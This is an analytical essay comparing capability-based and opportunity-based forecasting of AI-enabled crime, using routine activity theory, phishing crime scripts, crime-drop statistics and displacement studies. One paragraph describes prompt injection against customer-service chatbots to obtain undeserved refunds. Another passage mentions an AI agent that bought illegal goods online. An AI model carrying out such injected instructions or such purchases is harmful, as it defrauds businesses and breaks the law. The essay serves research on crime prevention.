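# Forecasting AI-Enabled Crime from Opportunities or from AI Capabilities

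## Two ways to forecast AI-enabled crime

AI-enabled crime is crime in which the offender uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a tool. For example, a fraudster may use a chatbot to write to victims in a language the fraudster cannot speak, or clone the voice of a victim's relative for a phone call. Most forecasts of such crime are capability-based, meaning that researchers test what a model can do and infer what offenders could do with it. Opportunity-based forecasts use an older approach from criminology. They predict crime from changes in the supply of things worth stealing, the people and systems that protect them, and the daily habits that leave them exposed.

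The choice of forecasting method affects prevention as well as accuracy. If AI-enabled crime rises with AI capabilities, the AI model is the natural place to intervene. If it rises with opportunities for crime, banks, telephone networks and mail providers have a larger role in prevention than AI companies.

### Crimes with, against and by AI

In *Artificial intelligence and crime*, a primer for criminologists, Hayward and Maas (2021) divided the field into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. Campedelli (2025) gives examples of each in *A Criminology of Machines*. Offenders commit crimes with AI when they use it to trick people into handing over money or access. They commit crimes against AI when they corrupt a model's training data or feed the model inputs that make it misbehave. In crimes by AI, the system itself carries out the offending act. For example, an AI agent, a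 program that acts with some independence, bought illegal goods online. Campedelli also warns against calling every misdeed by an AI agent a crime, since some break only a norm or a civil rule.

A crime counts as AI-enabled only if the offender uses AI as a tool. Corrupting an AI model's training data is a crime against AI, but it is AI-enabled only if the saboteur uses AI to do it, for example by having a chatbot write the corrupt data. Other typologies make this distinction less clearly. *AI crime* (Maras, 2026), written for the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, sorts offences by the role of "the machine". It therefore puts AI-written malware in the same class as attacks on AI models, although only the malware author necessarily uses AI as a tool.

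These offences are harder to count than to define. Maras points out that no worldwide standard exists for recording AI crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which tallies complaints from the public to the Internet Crime Complaint Center in the United States, labels 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints (about 2%) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million out of $20.9 billion (about 4%). Among investment scams, complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of $8.6 billion in losses, and the FBI takes this small share as proof that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That inference is weak, because the share would also be small if most fraudsters did not use AI.

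### One fraud from first contact to cash

The main theory behind opportunity-based forecasts is routine activity theory, which the criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979 with a statistical test on American crime rates. They argued that a crime occurs when a likely offender and a suitable target meet in the absence of a capable guardian. Textbooks usually write "motivated offender". According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper that applies crime theories to AI systems, Felson preferred "likely" because the theory deliberately leaves motive aside, taking the supply of offenders as given and explaining crime through targets and guardians.

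Leclerc and Morgenthaler (2023), in *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, reviewed 19 studies of how offenders carry out online frauds such as phishing. Several of the studies used a "crime script", a step-by-step account of an offence. Two Dutch criminologists, Loggen and Leukfeldt, reconstructed a phishing script in which a group first gathers fake bank websites, ready-made messages and software to send them in bulk. The group also recruits money mules, people who lend their bank accounts for a commission.

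The messages then go out, each appearing to come from the recipient's bank and linking to a fake site, where some recipients type in their login details. The suitable target is a bank account with money in it whose owner reads messages from strangers. Possible guardians are the mail provider's spam filter, the company that hosts the fake site, and the recipient's suspicion.

A login alone is rarely enough, because the bank also asks for a one-time code. The offender therefore phones the customer, poses as a bank employee and claims that a new security measure requires the customer to read the code aloud. The code serves as a guardian, and the customer loses its protection by disclosing it.

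The offender uses the code to move the money to a mule's account. The bank's payment monitoring can still stop or delay the transfer. If it does not, somebody withdraws the cash from an ATM, or buys goods such as cars and resells them. Leclerc and Morgenthaler stress the mules because without them offenders would have to send the money to their own accounts, where the bank or the police could identify them.

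Later versions of the theory add two roles alongside the guardian. Handlers restrain offenders, as a parent might after learning that a student has been lending out a bank card. Place managers control the settings where crimes happen, and online the place managers are the operators of mail services and telephone networks. The routine activity in this fraud is remote banking. Because people expect messages and calls from their bank, offenders can send them false ones.

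Routine activity theory was developed to explain burglary and street crime, where offender and target must be in the same place at the same time, but a phishing message can wait in an inbox for days. *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime* tested the theory on six cybercrimes in a sample of 9,161 people. Visibility clearly affected who became a victim, while results for accessibility and people's own guardianship varied, so the theory partly applies to cybercrime. But a study of individual victims is poorly suited to detecting guardians the victims never see, such as the bank's payment monitoring in the fraud above.

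### From a test score to a forecast

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to score AI models. Cybench, for example, consists of 40 "capture the flag" tasks, exercises from hacking contests in which the solver must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench measures each task's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it. A model's score shows how many isolated technical problems it can solve under test conditions, but not how many people want to commit a crime or whether a bank would stop a fraudulent payment.

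*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to turn a benchmark score into a crime forecast. The forecaster first estimates the risk from offenders who use little or no AI, then chooses a benchmark as an indicator for parts of the crime. Next, the forecaster asks experts how much an AI model with a given score would increase the rate of attacks or their chance of success. This improvement over existing tools is called uplift. A simulation then combines the estimates into a total risk.

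The result of this chain depends mostly on the experts' judgement, because the benchmark doesn't measure uplift. The result can also be inflated by assuming that offenders have complete access to a model's dangerous capabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies a similar approach to hacking, makes this assumption. In routine activity terms, it leaves out one guardian, the AI company that refuses requests or closes accounts. For the phishing fraud, a forecaster might find tests of persuasive writing for the messages and of voice imitation for the call. Recruiting a mule is harder to test, and withdrawing the cash is harder still.

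### Offenders, attempts and successes

Both kinds of forecast become easier to compare once the number of crimes is split into factors:

crimes = offenders × attempts per offender × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose 1,000 offenders each send 10,000 messages a year, and one message in 100,000 leads to a theft. Their 10 million messages result in 100 thefts. If an AI system makes writing and sending messages so cheap that each offender sends ten times as many, and nothing else changes, 100 million messages result in 1,000 thefts.

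Suppose next that the banks introduce a payment check that stops 90% of the thefts at the transfer. The chance of success falls to one in a million and the total falls back to 100, even though the AI is as capable as before and offenders make as many attempts. In general, a check that stops a share 1 − 1/k of thefts cancels a k-fold rise in attempts, so a hundredfold rise would need a check that stops 99%. The last few percentage points matter because a check that stops 95% lets through half as many thefts as one that stops 90%.

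Multiplication also goes wrong at the top end, because targets run out. Assume that only 500 accounts are suitable, that thefts fall on them at random, and that an account once emptied yields nothing more that year. If the simple formula gives M thefts and there are T targets, the chance that a particular account escapes is about e^(−M/T), and the expected number of crimes is

T × (1 − e^(−M/T))

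With T = 500, the capped formula gives about 91 crimes instead of the original 100, and about 432 instead of 1,000 after attempts rise tenfold. If attempts rose tenfold again, it would give almost exactly 500 instead of 10,000. The first tenfold rise therefore multiplies crime by less than five, and the second adds only about 16%.

The limit can also lie with the offenders. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of how cybercriminals adopt AI, uses an earlier six-stage model of how a criminal business grows. The business needs certain preconditions and must overcome barriers to entry such as skill. It then looks for a way to scale up, may meet bottlenecks, depends on defenders being absent or ineffective, and finally reaches saturation. The study includes the tedious work of administration and cashing out among the barriers to scale. If the phishing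 group has enough money mules for 120 withdrawals a year, 1,000 successful deceptions still produce only about 120 completed thefts.

The factors also influence one another. Easier attempts may draw in less skilled offenders, who succeed less often, and people who receive ten times as many fake bank messages may grow warier. But easier attempts can also make small accounts worth robbing, which raises the cap. The gain also depends on the script. *Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) draws on 50 studies to describe online romance scams in nine scenes, one of which, building trust, can last months. Conversation takes far more of the offender's time in these scams than in a bulk phishing campaign, so an AI system that holds the conversation could raise attempts per offender by more.

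### Where capability and opportunity overlap

Ekblom and Tilley (2000), in *Going equipped*, observed that offenders can exploit an opportunity only if they have the resources for it. For example, a Brazilian's bank account is barely a target for phone calls from a gang that speaks no Portuguese. It becomes one when software can translate and speak for the gang, even though the account holder's habits and the bank's safeguards are unchanged. A capability forecaster would record this as uplift, and an opportunity forecaster as a new suitable target.

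AI can also weaken guardianship. Tong (2025), in *The New Actor*, notes that AI translation has reduced the grammar and spelling mistakes that used to mark messages from foreign criminals. Those mistakes protected people who knew to look for them. Situational crime prevention, the practical method that developed alongside routine activity theory, tries among other things to increase the effort and risk of an offence. AI that does an offender's work reduces the effort.

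Firms that adopt AI also become targets in a new way. Hughes and colleagues mention customer-service chatbots, which outsiders can attack through prompt injection, inserting text that the model follows as an instruction. If a shop lets its chatbot issue refunds, a customer who uses prompt injection to get an undeserved one commits a crime against AI without using AI. If the customer sets another AI system to try a thousand such conversations, the crime is also AI-enabled, and it depends as much on the shop's decision to adopt AI as on the attacker's software. Better models encourage more firms to adopt AI, so capability can create opportunity after a delay. Guardians benefit from AI too. Tong cites a 2023 survey of 6,000 people in which 78.5% reported AI spam filtering at work.

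Because the causes cannot be cleanly separated, a workable comparison has to distinguish the forecasts by the evidence they use. A capability-based forecast may use test scores and estimates of uplift based on those scores. An opportunity-based forecast may use measures such as the number of customers who can send instant payments, the share of transfers that banks check, or the number of firms whose chatbots can move money.

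### What "predicts better" has to mean

Both views can explain almost any outcome after the fact. If fraud rises, an opportunity theorist can point to a missing guardian. If fraud doesn't rise after a strong new model appears, a capability theorist can say that criminals are slow to adopt it. So each side has to state in advance which indicators it will use and how long a delay it expects.

The two methods must also forecast the same outcome. In the FBI's figures, phishing and spoofing make up 19% of complaints and 1% of losses, while investment fraud makes up 7% of complaints and 41% of losses. A forecaster could therefore be right about one measure and badly wrong about the other. Crime labelled as AI-enabled is an unreliable outcome to forecast because the label depends on what victims notice. The total for a given type of fraud is more stable, but it includes offences committed without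 AI.

The next step is to compare the forecasters' errors as ratios. If the capability forecaster predicts 1,000 thefts, the opportunity forecaster predicts 100, and the actual count is 200, the first is wrong by a factor of five and the second by a factor of two. Ratios are fairer than differences because a forecast that is too low can never miss by more than the actual count, whereas one that is too high can miss by any amount. Both forecasts should also be more accurate than a baseline that predicts next year will look like this one.

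The views part most clearly when one condition moves and the other stands still.

| Starting point of the forecast | AI capability jumps; targets and safeguards stay the same | Capability stays the same; targets or safeguards change |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Crime rises, most where AI takes over the steps that cost offenders the most time or skill | Crime keeps to its existing trend |
| Opportunity | The total changes little; offenders use AI in place of older tools | Crime rises where reachable targets multiply or checks lapse, and falls where checks tighten |

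In the worked example, if attempts rise tenfold, the capability forecaster expects 1,000 thefts and the opportunity forecaster expects about 100. The formula alone doesn't support the lower figure, so the opportunity forecaster has to explain what limits thefts. There may be too few money mules or suitable accounts, or the bank's checks may already catch the extra attempts. If no such limit exists, the capability forecast should be more accurate. But if AI capability stays fixed and a new payment check stops 90% of thefts, the original 100 should fall to 10, and a forecaster who watches only benchmark scores would have no reason to expect a fall.

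## Long-run crime trends and changes in daily life

Reported crime in the United States rose steeply in the 1960s. Police figures in *Crimes and Crime Rates by Type of Offense*, a table in the US Census Bureau's statistical yearbook, show that the robbery rate rose from 60 per 100,000 people in 1960 to 209 in 1974, and the burglary rate from 509 to 1,438. Most criminologists of the time explained crime by the deprivation and frustration of offenders. Their theories implied that crime should fall, because deprivation was shrinking. Capowich's *Testing Cohen's Routine Activity Theory* reports that median family income in American cities rose by 16% between 1959 and 1967, while the number of people below the poverty line there fell from 11.3 million to 8.3 million. In the 1970s unemployment rose, and the growth of crime slowed.

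Cohen and Felson argued in a 1979 paper that crime could rise without any change in offenders, because growing prosperity meant that people spent more time away from home and had more things there worth stealing.

### Empty homes and lighter televisions

To measure how far daily life had moved away from the home, Cohen and Felson built an index they called the household activity ratio:

household activity ratio = (married women in the labour force with a husband present + households without a married couple) / all households

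Cohen and Felson's ratio is the share of households that are either married couples with a working wife or people living alone or in other arrangements. If 100 households include 75 married couples, 25 of them with a working wife, and 25 other households, the ratio is (25 + 25)/100, or 0.50. If a generation later there are 65 couples, 30 of them with a working wife, and 35 other households, the ratio is 0.65. Cohen and Felson reasoned that both kinds of household spend more time away from home and among strangers, and that people who live apart also buy their own sets of durable goods. The index is crude because it treats a widow who rarely goes out as being as exposed as a young man living alone.

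Other figures were consistent with this. Census interviewers who called at homes between eight and nine in the morning found nobody home almost 50% more often in 1971 than in 1960. Daytime home burglaries rose from about 16% of all burglaries in 1960 to about 33% in the mid-1970s, while the share at commercial premises, which are usually empty at night regardless of families' routines, fell from about 60% to 36%.

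Some goods had also become lighter. The lightest television in the Sears catalogue weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970. Cohen and Felson also calculated that for every $100 Americans spent on vehicles and parts in 1975, thieves stole about $26 worth. The figure was about $7 for electronic appliances and 12 cents for furniture and other household appliances, which are heavy for their price.

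Cohen and Felson then ran regressions on annual American data from 1947 to 1974 for homicide, rape, aggravated assault, robbery and burglary. After controlling for unemployment and the share of the population aged 15 to 24, they found a statistically significant association between a higher household activity ratio and a higher rate of each offence. This is impressive for an index that contains no information about offenders. But 28 annual observations from one country cannot rule out other causes, because much else changed in the same years. Capowich added that studies of the national series had never tested the theory in individual households, where it is supposed to operate.

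### The forecast for the 1980s

In *Property Crime Rates in the United States* (1980), Cohen, Felson and Land used the theory to forecast crime in the 1980s. They estimated equations on data for 1947 to 1972, with variables including the density of people at home, consumer spending and cars per head. The equations were reasonably accurate for 1973 to 1977, years left out of the estimation. For the 1980s, the equations implied that robbery and car theft would fall substantially, while burglary might keep rising or at least fall less.

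| Offence | Forecast for the 1980s | Rate in 1977 | Rate in 1985 | Rate in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | Substantial drop | 190.7 | 209.3 | 256.3 |
| Car theft | Substantial drop | 451.9 | 463.5 | 655.8 |
| Burglary | Growth, or a smaller drop | 1,419.8 | 1,291.7 | 1,232.2 |

The rates are police-recorded offences per 100,000 people. Burglary was the only one of the three offences to fall, although it was the only one the equations had identified as unlikely to do so. The forecast looks slightly better if the comparison starts in 1980, when crime spiked. By 1985, robbery had fallen by 17% and car theft by 8% from their 1980 rates, but burglary had fallen by 23%, so the predicted order was still wrong.

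A rival forecast from the same year did better by counting potential offenders. Alfred Blumstein and two colleagues predicted that crime would peak in 1980, as the baby boomers left the ages at which people offend most. The total recorded crime rate did peak that year, at 5,950 per 100,000, the highest in the table, which covers 1960 to 2002. The National Academies' *Understanding Crime Trends* calls this forecast relatively easy, since demographers can trace age groups years ahead. The forecast was less accurate for violent crime, which passed its 1980 level in 1986 and kept rising until 1991. Still, routine activity theory takes the supply of offenders as given, and that supply was the only factor this more accurate forecast used.

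### Crime fell while homes stayed empty

The fall in crime that began in the early 1990s was a harder test. American property crime has dropped by about 60% in 30 years, according to Our World in Data. *Why did Crime Drop?* (Farrell, Tilley and Tseloni, 2014) reports that, in victim surveys for England and Wales, household crime was 64% below its 1993 peak by 2012 and violent crime was 56% below its 1995 peak.

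People had not gone back to staying at home. The household activity ratio can be rewritten to show this. If m is the share of households that are married couples and p the share of wives in the labour force, the ratio is roughly

mp + (1 − m) = 1 − m(1 − p)

Married couples made up about 55% of American households in the 1990 census and 48% in 2010. If 60% of wives were in the labor force in both years, the household activity ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.81. Extending the 1979 regressions forward would therefore have predicted somewhat more crime in 2010 than in 1990.

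Opportunity theorists respond with the security hypothesis. *The Crime Drop and the Security Hypothesis* (Farrell, Tseloni, Mailley and Tilley, 2011) attributes the fall in crime to more and better security. Households and firms in rich countries had invested heavily in locks, alarms and other devices, which made crime harder and riskier. The best evidence is that car theft fell as electronic immobilisers spread. In *Domestic burglary drop and the security hypothesis* (2017), Tseloni, Farrell and colleagues analysed the Crime Survey for England and Wales from 1992 to 2011/12 and concluded that household security devices helped cause the fall in burglary.

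Violence is harder to explain by better security, because a better door lock does not stop a fight outside a pub. The 2011 paper contains two conjectures about the link. The first is that burglary and car theft may be "debut crimes", which start criminal careers, so blocking them keeps some young people from progressing to violence. The second is that they may be "keystone crimes", which make other crimes possible, as when a gang uses a stolen car for a robbery. If either is right, violence should fall some time after property crime. *Did violence fall after property crime?* (Farrell, Tseloni and Chenevoy, 2018) offers preliminary evidence of a delay of about three years for some forms of violence.

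Farrell and colleagues compared this account with its rivals by putting 17 explanations through four tests. An explanation must apply across countries, and it must be compatible with the decades of rising crime before the fall. It must also allow for offences that rose while others fell, such as phone theft and online crime, and for differences in timing between places and types of crime. Imprisonment fails the first test because crime fell in Canada at the same time as in the United States, although Canada did not imprison more people. Explanations based on there being fewer offenders, or people being less inclined to offend, such as legal abortion or the removal of lead from petrol, do not easily explain the rise in phone theft, since fewer thieves should also have stolen fewer phones. Farrell and colleagues found that only security passed all four tests.

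The result is weaker than it sounds, partly because proponents of the security hypothesis designed the tests. More importantly, the last two tests favour any theory that treats each type of crime separately. Such a theory can attribute a fall in burglary to better security and a rise in phone theft to more tempting phones, so it will always be compatible with a mixed record. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient, and they say early on that "this essay will not make predictions".

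Richard Rosenfeld, an American criminologist, linked crime to inflation, arguing that rising prices push shoppers towards stolen goods. Farrell and colleagues rejected this explanation because American inflation fell from 1980, a decade or more before crime did. Inflation nonetheless plays a major role in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *HFG National Crime Forecast* (2023), whose original projection of continued decline held up well for property crime and less well for violent crime. The property crime result is poor support for the inflation mechanism, though, because inflation jumped during the pandemic, which the forecasters had not expected, and property crime still followed the projection.

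Farrell and his co-authors could attribute the 1990s fall in crime to better security without adding a new cause to the theory, because it had included guardians from the beginning. But they did change the indicator, from where people spend their time to how well their property is protected, and they changed it after the fall had happened. The car and burglary studies still test the hypothesis, because their data on devices are separate from the crime counts and could have contradicted it. The extension to crime in general does not yet have such support, and the 2011 paper describes the wider case as "not established".

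This episode suggests that indicators used to forecast AI-enabled crime may stop working. A forecaster in 1990 who tracked time away from home but ignored locks would have missed the largest change in crime for a generation, even though both belong to the same theory. A forecaster today who tracks how many people use instant payments, but not the checks on those payments, could make the same mistake.

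### When the streets emptied

The trends above took decades, but the COVID-19 lockdowns of 2020 changed routines within days, while offenders' tools stayed almost the same. A forecaster who watched only offenders' capabilities would have expected crime to continue much as before.

Nivette and colleagues, in *A global analysis of the impact of COVID-19 stay-at-home restrictions on crime* (2021), collected daily police counts for 27 cities in 23 countries. They compared crime after each stay-at-home order with the level expected from earlier counts. Crime fell by 37% on average. Robbery and theft fell by almost half, vehicle theft by 39%, assault by 35%, burglary by 28% and homicide by only 14%. Crime fell more where limits on movement were stricter, as an opportunity theorist would expect. It tended to reach a low point a few weeks into the restrictions and then rise again.

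Burglary probably fell less than street theft during lockdowns because shops and offices stood empty, even though residents were home all day to guard their houses. Lockdowns also kept offenders at home, and they may have changed how readily victims reported crimes and how the police recorded them, so their effect on crime cannot be attributed only to changes in targets and guardians.

Some crime rose in Britain during the pandemic. In *Cybercrime and shifts in opportunities during COVID-19*, Buil-Gil and colleagues (2021) examined reports to Action Fraud, the national reporting centre, from May 2019 to May 2020. Cybercrime rose most sharply in the two months with the strictest lockdown rules. The largest increases were in online shopping and auction fraud and in the hacking of social media and email accounts, and the rise affected individuals more than organisations. The Office for National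 Statistics later estimated that fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales were 43% higher in the year to June 2021 than two years earlier.

A study of police records in Northern Ireland by Buil-Gil, Zeng and Kemp found that offline crime returned to its earlier level when lockdown restrictions eased, while cybercrime stayed high. People may have kept some of their new habits, such as shopping online. Offenders who learned online fraud during the lockdowns may also have had no reason to stop, which would be a change in offenders rather than in opportunity. Crime counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

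The lockdowns are the best evidence so far on how crime responds when opportunities change but capabilities do not. Crime changed quickly and by large amounts, in the direction the opportunity view implies. The lockdowns provide less evidence about the reverse case, where tools improve suddenly and routines stay the same.

### Online habits and individual risk

If daily routines drive crime, people with riskier routines should become victims more often. Researchers have tested this online mainly with surveys that ask about internet habits and past victimisation. *Online Routines and Identity Theft Victimization* (Reyns, 2013) analysed responses from nearly 6,000 people in the British Crime Survey. Those who banked online or used email and instant messaging were about 50% more likely to have suffered identity theft than those who did not, and those who shopped online or downloaded files were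 about 30% more likely. In a Florida survey of 922 adults, Pratt, Holtfreter and Reisig (2010) found that age and education affected the chance of being targeted by online fraud only through time spent online and online purchases.

Other results are weaker. Ngo and Paternoster (2011) asked 295 college students about seven kinds of cybercrime and found that few of their measures of online routine made a consistent difference. The study of six cybercrimes, in which only visibility had a clear effect, falls between this result and the stronger ones.

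Even the stronger associations predict little about a particular person. Suppose 4% of people who do not bank online suffer identity theft in a year, and the risk is 50% higher for those who do. Then 6% of online bankers become victims, so predicting that a given online banker will be a victim would be wrong 94% of the time. The added risk matters far more across a population. If 10 million people moved to online banking, there would be about 200,000 more victims a year at those rates. Opportunity measures are therefore better suited to forecasting totals than to identifying victims.

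Victimization may also change people's routines, a possibility Capowich raised for burglary. Someone who has lost money to online fraud may install security software or stop shopping on unfamiliar sites. A survey conducted only once then records a careful person who has been defrauded, which makes the precautions look useless or even harmful.

### Is opportunity defined after the fact?

An older complaint, that routine activity theory is true by definition, underlies the debates over the crime drop and the survey results. If a thief steals a bicycle, the theft itself is taken to show that the bicycle was a suitable target and that nobody nearby was a capable guardian, so no theft could contradict the theory.

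In *Routine Activities Theory?*, Steinmetz (2025) argues that Cohen and Felson's original theory is vague about which social changes matter, which routines produce crime, and how one leads to the other. He also argues that it defines targets and guardians both as necessary conditions for a crime and as what the offender perceives. The first meaning merely describes a crime that has happened, while the second makes the theory indistinguishable from rational choice or deterrence theory, in which offenders weigh gains against risks. He recommends treating the theory as a descriptive "approach", Cohen and Felson's own word, rather than a standalone causal explanation.

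In *Twelve Tests for Tautology, Applied to the Routine Activity Approach*, Felson (2025) returns to the 1979 text to answer the charge that the approach is circular. He applies twelve tests, including whether the claims allow exceptions, whether cause and effect can be separated in time, and whether an experiment is possible. He concludes that the original approach passes them all.

Felson is right that the 1979 regressions were not circular. The household activity ratio comes from census and employment data and contains no information about crime, so the association could have been negative. The forecast for the 1980s also failed, which could not have happened if the theory were true by definition. Steinmetz is right that the theory is often used circularly after a crime wave, when analysts look for whichever guardian was missing. His complaint that the theory is vague is more damaging for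 forecasters. The theory provides a list of places to look, but forecasters have to choose between working wives, door locks and payment checks themselves.

Better measurement could narrow that choice. *Making environmental criminology smarter* (Birks, Davies and colleagues, 2026) uses smartphone location data from 16- to 24-year-olds in urban Australia to work out which places people visit, the paths they take between them and the area they cover. This replaces proxies such as employment status with a record of where people went. Birks and colleagues want to check assumptions that they describe as foundational but untested. An equivalent for online fraud would have to record which messages, calls and payment requests reach people, and mail providers, telephone companies and banks hold that data.

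Measurement would still not show whether opportunity creates crimes or only decides where they happen. Clarke (2012), a founder of situational crime prevention, recalls that *Crime as Opportunity*, the 1976 study he co-wrote, did not try to settle this. If opportunity only fixed the time and place of an offence, removing it would move the offence somewhere else. Clarke and Felson did not feel able to call opportunity a cause of crime until 1998.

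## Where crime goes when targets are secured

A forecast of total crime depends on whether opportunity creates crimes or only decides where they happen. Displacement occurs when blocked offenders move to another place, time, target, method or type of crime. In the phishing example, the payment check cut thefts from 100 to 10. But if every blocked offender finds an equally good alternative, there are still 100 thefts in the country, and the forecast was right only about bank transfers.

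If a safeguard blocks G crimes and offenders replace a share d of them, then

net fall in crime = G × (1 − d)

Blocking the 90 thefts produces a net fall of about 79 if d is one eighth, 45 if d is one half, and zero if d is 1. A value near 1 would support the capability view, because the amount of crime would then depend on what offenders can do rather than on which targets are open.

### Six kinds of displacement

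A phishing gang that can no longer rob one bank's customers might turn to another bank's customers (target displacement) or to another country (spatial). It might send its messages at weekends, when fewer bank staff are watching (temporal), or phone people instead of sending them to a fake website (tactical). It might also give up phishing for romance scams (offence). In perpetrator displacement, the police arrest the gang and a new one exploits the same opportunity.

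Each kind of displacement shows up only in certain statistics. A count of phishing at one bank misses thieves who move to another bank, and a count of all phishing misses those who move to romance scams. Displacement can also change how much harm is done. A burglar who takes up shoplifting probably does less harm, whereas a car thief who starts breaking into houses for the keys does more.

The opposite effect is diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among targets that a measure does not protect. Offenders may overestimate how far the measure reaches, or decide that other targets nearby are no longer worth the effort.

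### Measuring how much crime moves

Bowers and Johnson (2003) introduced the weighted displacement quotient in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*. It needs crime counts from before and after a prevention measure in three areas: the treated area A, a surrounding buffer B into which crime might move, and a control area C, which shows the general trend.

quotient = (change in B/C) ÷ (change in A/C)

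Suppose crimes fall from 100 to 60 in A and rise from 50 to 55 in B, while C stays at 200. B/C rises by 0.025, from 0.25 to 0.275, and A/C falls by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.3. The quotient is 0.025 ÷ (−0.2), or −0.125, which means that displacement to the adjacent area, B, offset one eighth of the reduction in A. The net fall is 35 crimes instead of 40. A quotient of −1 would mean that displacement cancelled the whole reduction, and a positive quotient points to diffusion.

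In a project to reduce crime in rented housing in Lancashire, England, crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the treated area and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, while they rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. These counts give a quotient of 0.26, so the buffer seems to have benefited too. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American research centre that published the example, reports a quotient of 0.411, which does not follow from the counts.

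Wheeler and Ratcliffe (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, point out that the quotient is unstable when counts are low and has no simple margin of error. In the invented example, chance alone can easily shift the difference between two counts of about 50 by 10 in either direction. If B had ended at 45 instead of 55, the quotient would have been +0.125, and the project would have seemed to spread its benefits.

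Wheeler and Ratcliffe's alternative adds the change in the treated area to the change in the buffer, each measured against its own control area, and an analyst can work out its margin of error in a spreadsheet. By this test, a project with about 100 crimes in each area must prevent about 40 before the result clearly stands out from chance. A study that finds no displacement may therefore have had too few crimes to detect it.

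### Steering locks in Germany and Britain

A steering column lock holds the wheel when the key is out of the ignition. West Germany required one on new cars and all but the slowest new motorcycles from July 1961, and on existing ones by the end of June 1962. British manufacturers agreed to fit the locks from 1970 and 1971, but only to new cars. This difference created a natural experiment, which *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) followed over several decades.

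In West Germany, vehicle thefts were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960, and thefts per registered vehicle kept falling for about six years. Webb found that the 63% fall in car theft reported in older accounts came from a data error, because the police count included motorcycles in 1960 but not in 1963. Car thieves had almost no unprotected cars left to steal. Some may have turned to mopeds and motorcycles, which were stolen more often than cars by 1973. The steering-lock law did not cover the slowest mopeds, and a thief can break a lock more easily by forcing handlebars than a steering wheel.

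*Steering Column Locks and Car Theft* (Mayhew, Clarke and Hough, 1980) used London police data to examine whether the locks had reduced crime or only changed its pattern. New cars fell from 20.9% of stolen vehicles in the study sample in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973. Thieves in Britain had plenty of older cars to choose from, and the risk to those cars nearly doubled over the same period, while national vehicle thefts rose by 42%.

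Only 37% of London's cars had the lock in 1973, and the British researchers forecast that casual theft would start falling once coverage reached 81%, around 1980. The national rate of car theft did not fall in the 1980s, but it grew far more slowly than the rate of theft from inside vehicles, which doubled. The share of stolen cars that owners never got back also rose, which suggests that joyriders were giving up while professional thieves were not. The forecast was therefore partly right, and it was right about the casual thieves it concerned.

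### Immobilisers and the cars without them

An electronic immobiliser prevents an engine from starting without the right key. European Union law required one in every new car from October 1998, and the share of new Dutch cars with one rose from about 20% to 100% between 1994 and 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used Dutch records of stolen cars from 1995 to 2008 to study 24 common models. Because manufacturers made the device standard in different years for different models, they could separate its effect on theft from the effects of a car's age and model and from the general trend in theft. They also checked whether thefts of older cars rose once cars with immobilisers were on the market.

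Their regression gives a coefficient of −0.46 for cars with the device and +0.26 for older cars without it. The working paper treats these as percentages, but they are differences in natural logarithms, and the exact conversions are

e^(−0.46) ≈ 0.63 and e^(0.26) ≈ 1.30

Protected cars were thus stolen about 37% less often, and unprotected cars about 30% more often, than if immobilisers had never been introduced. The second estimate is imprecise, with a standard error half its size. The published version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the reduction at 40% after allowing for displacement.

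The effect on total thefts depends on how many cars have immobilisers. If a fleet would otherwise suffer 100 thefts a year and both effects hold at every stage, there are about 113 thefts when 25% of cars have immobilisers, 100 at 45%, 80 at 75% and 63 when every car has one. In the early years, displacement can therefore cancel the entire gain or even increase total thefts. The real effects must have varied over time, so 45% is only a rough guide to when thefts fall back to their original level.

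Evidence from other countries fits this pattern. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a study for the British Home Office, estimated when half of all vehicles had immobilisers in each of seven countries. Over the next five years, vehicle theft fell by 34% to 46% in all seven. Over the previous five years, the changes had ranged from a 33% fall in England and Wales to a 9% rise in Sweden and Australia. The fall in England and Wales began when fewer than 5% of vehicles had immobilisers, so something else must have started it. Morgan and colleagues tentatively credit immobilisers with between a quarter and a half of the total drop.

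Comparing protected with unprotected cars can exaggerate the benefit of protection, because thieves who switch to unprotected cars raise the theft rate of the comparison group. In the Dutch data, protected cars were stolen about 51% less often than unprotected ones in the same years, although the device cut their risk by only 37%. The same bias may affect the finding in *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) that thefts of American cars with immobilisers fell by 80% relative to a matched control group.

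The Dutch device cut theft by about half for the two cheapest classes of car but by only about 15% for executive cars, and the latter estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Van Ours and Vollaard suggest that joyriders and people looking for a ride home gave up more easily than professionals. Morgan and colleagues report that some of the remaining thieves turned to burglary and robbery to get the keys.

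### Pay phones at a New York bus terminal

The Port Authority Bus Terminal in Manhattan had nearly 350 pay phones in 1990, and "hustlers" used many of them to sell cheap international calls. They charged the calls to stolen calling-card numbers, which they bought from hackers or got by watching travellers dial. Bichler and Clarke's *Eliminating Pay Phone Toll Fraud at the Port Authority Bus Terminal* describes how the management stopped them.

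By the end of 1990 the terminal had blocked the dialling codes for international calls. The hustlers left but soon came back, having found that they could reach international lines through the access codes of long-distance companies. This change of method was tactical displacement. The management then removed about 90 phones and used gates to close off 110 others outside rush hours, which cut the fraud sharply but was ugly and expensive.

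The lasting solution was software that blocked every route to an international line and disabled the keypad after a call to a company's switchboard. In a trial on 24 phones in 1992, calls of more than ten minutes fell from 713 to 388 between comparable 12-day periods. By June all the terminal's phones had the software, and the hustlers disappeared.

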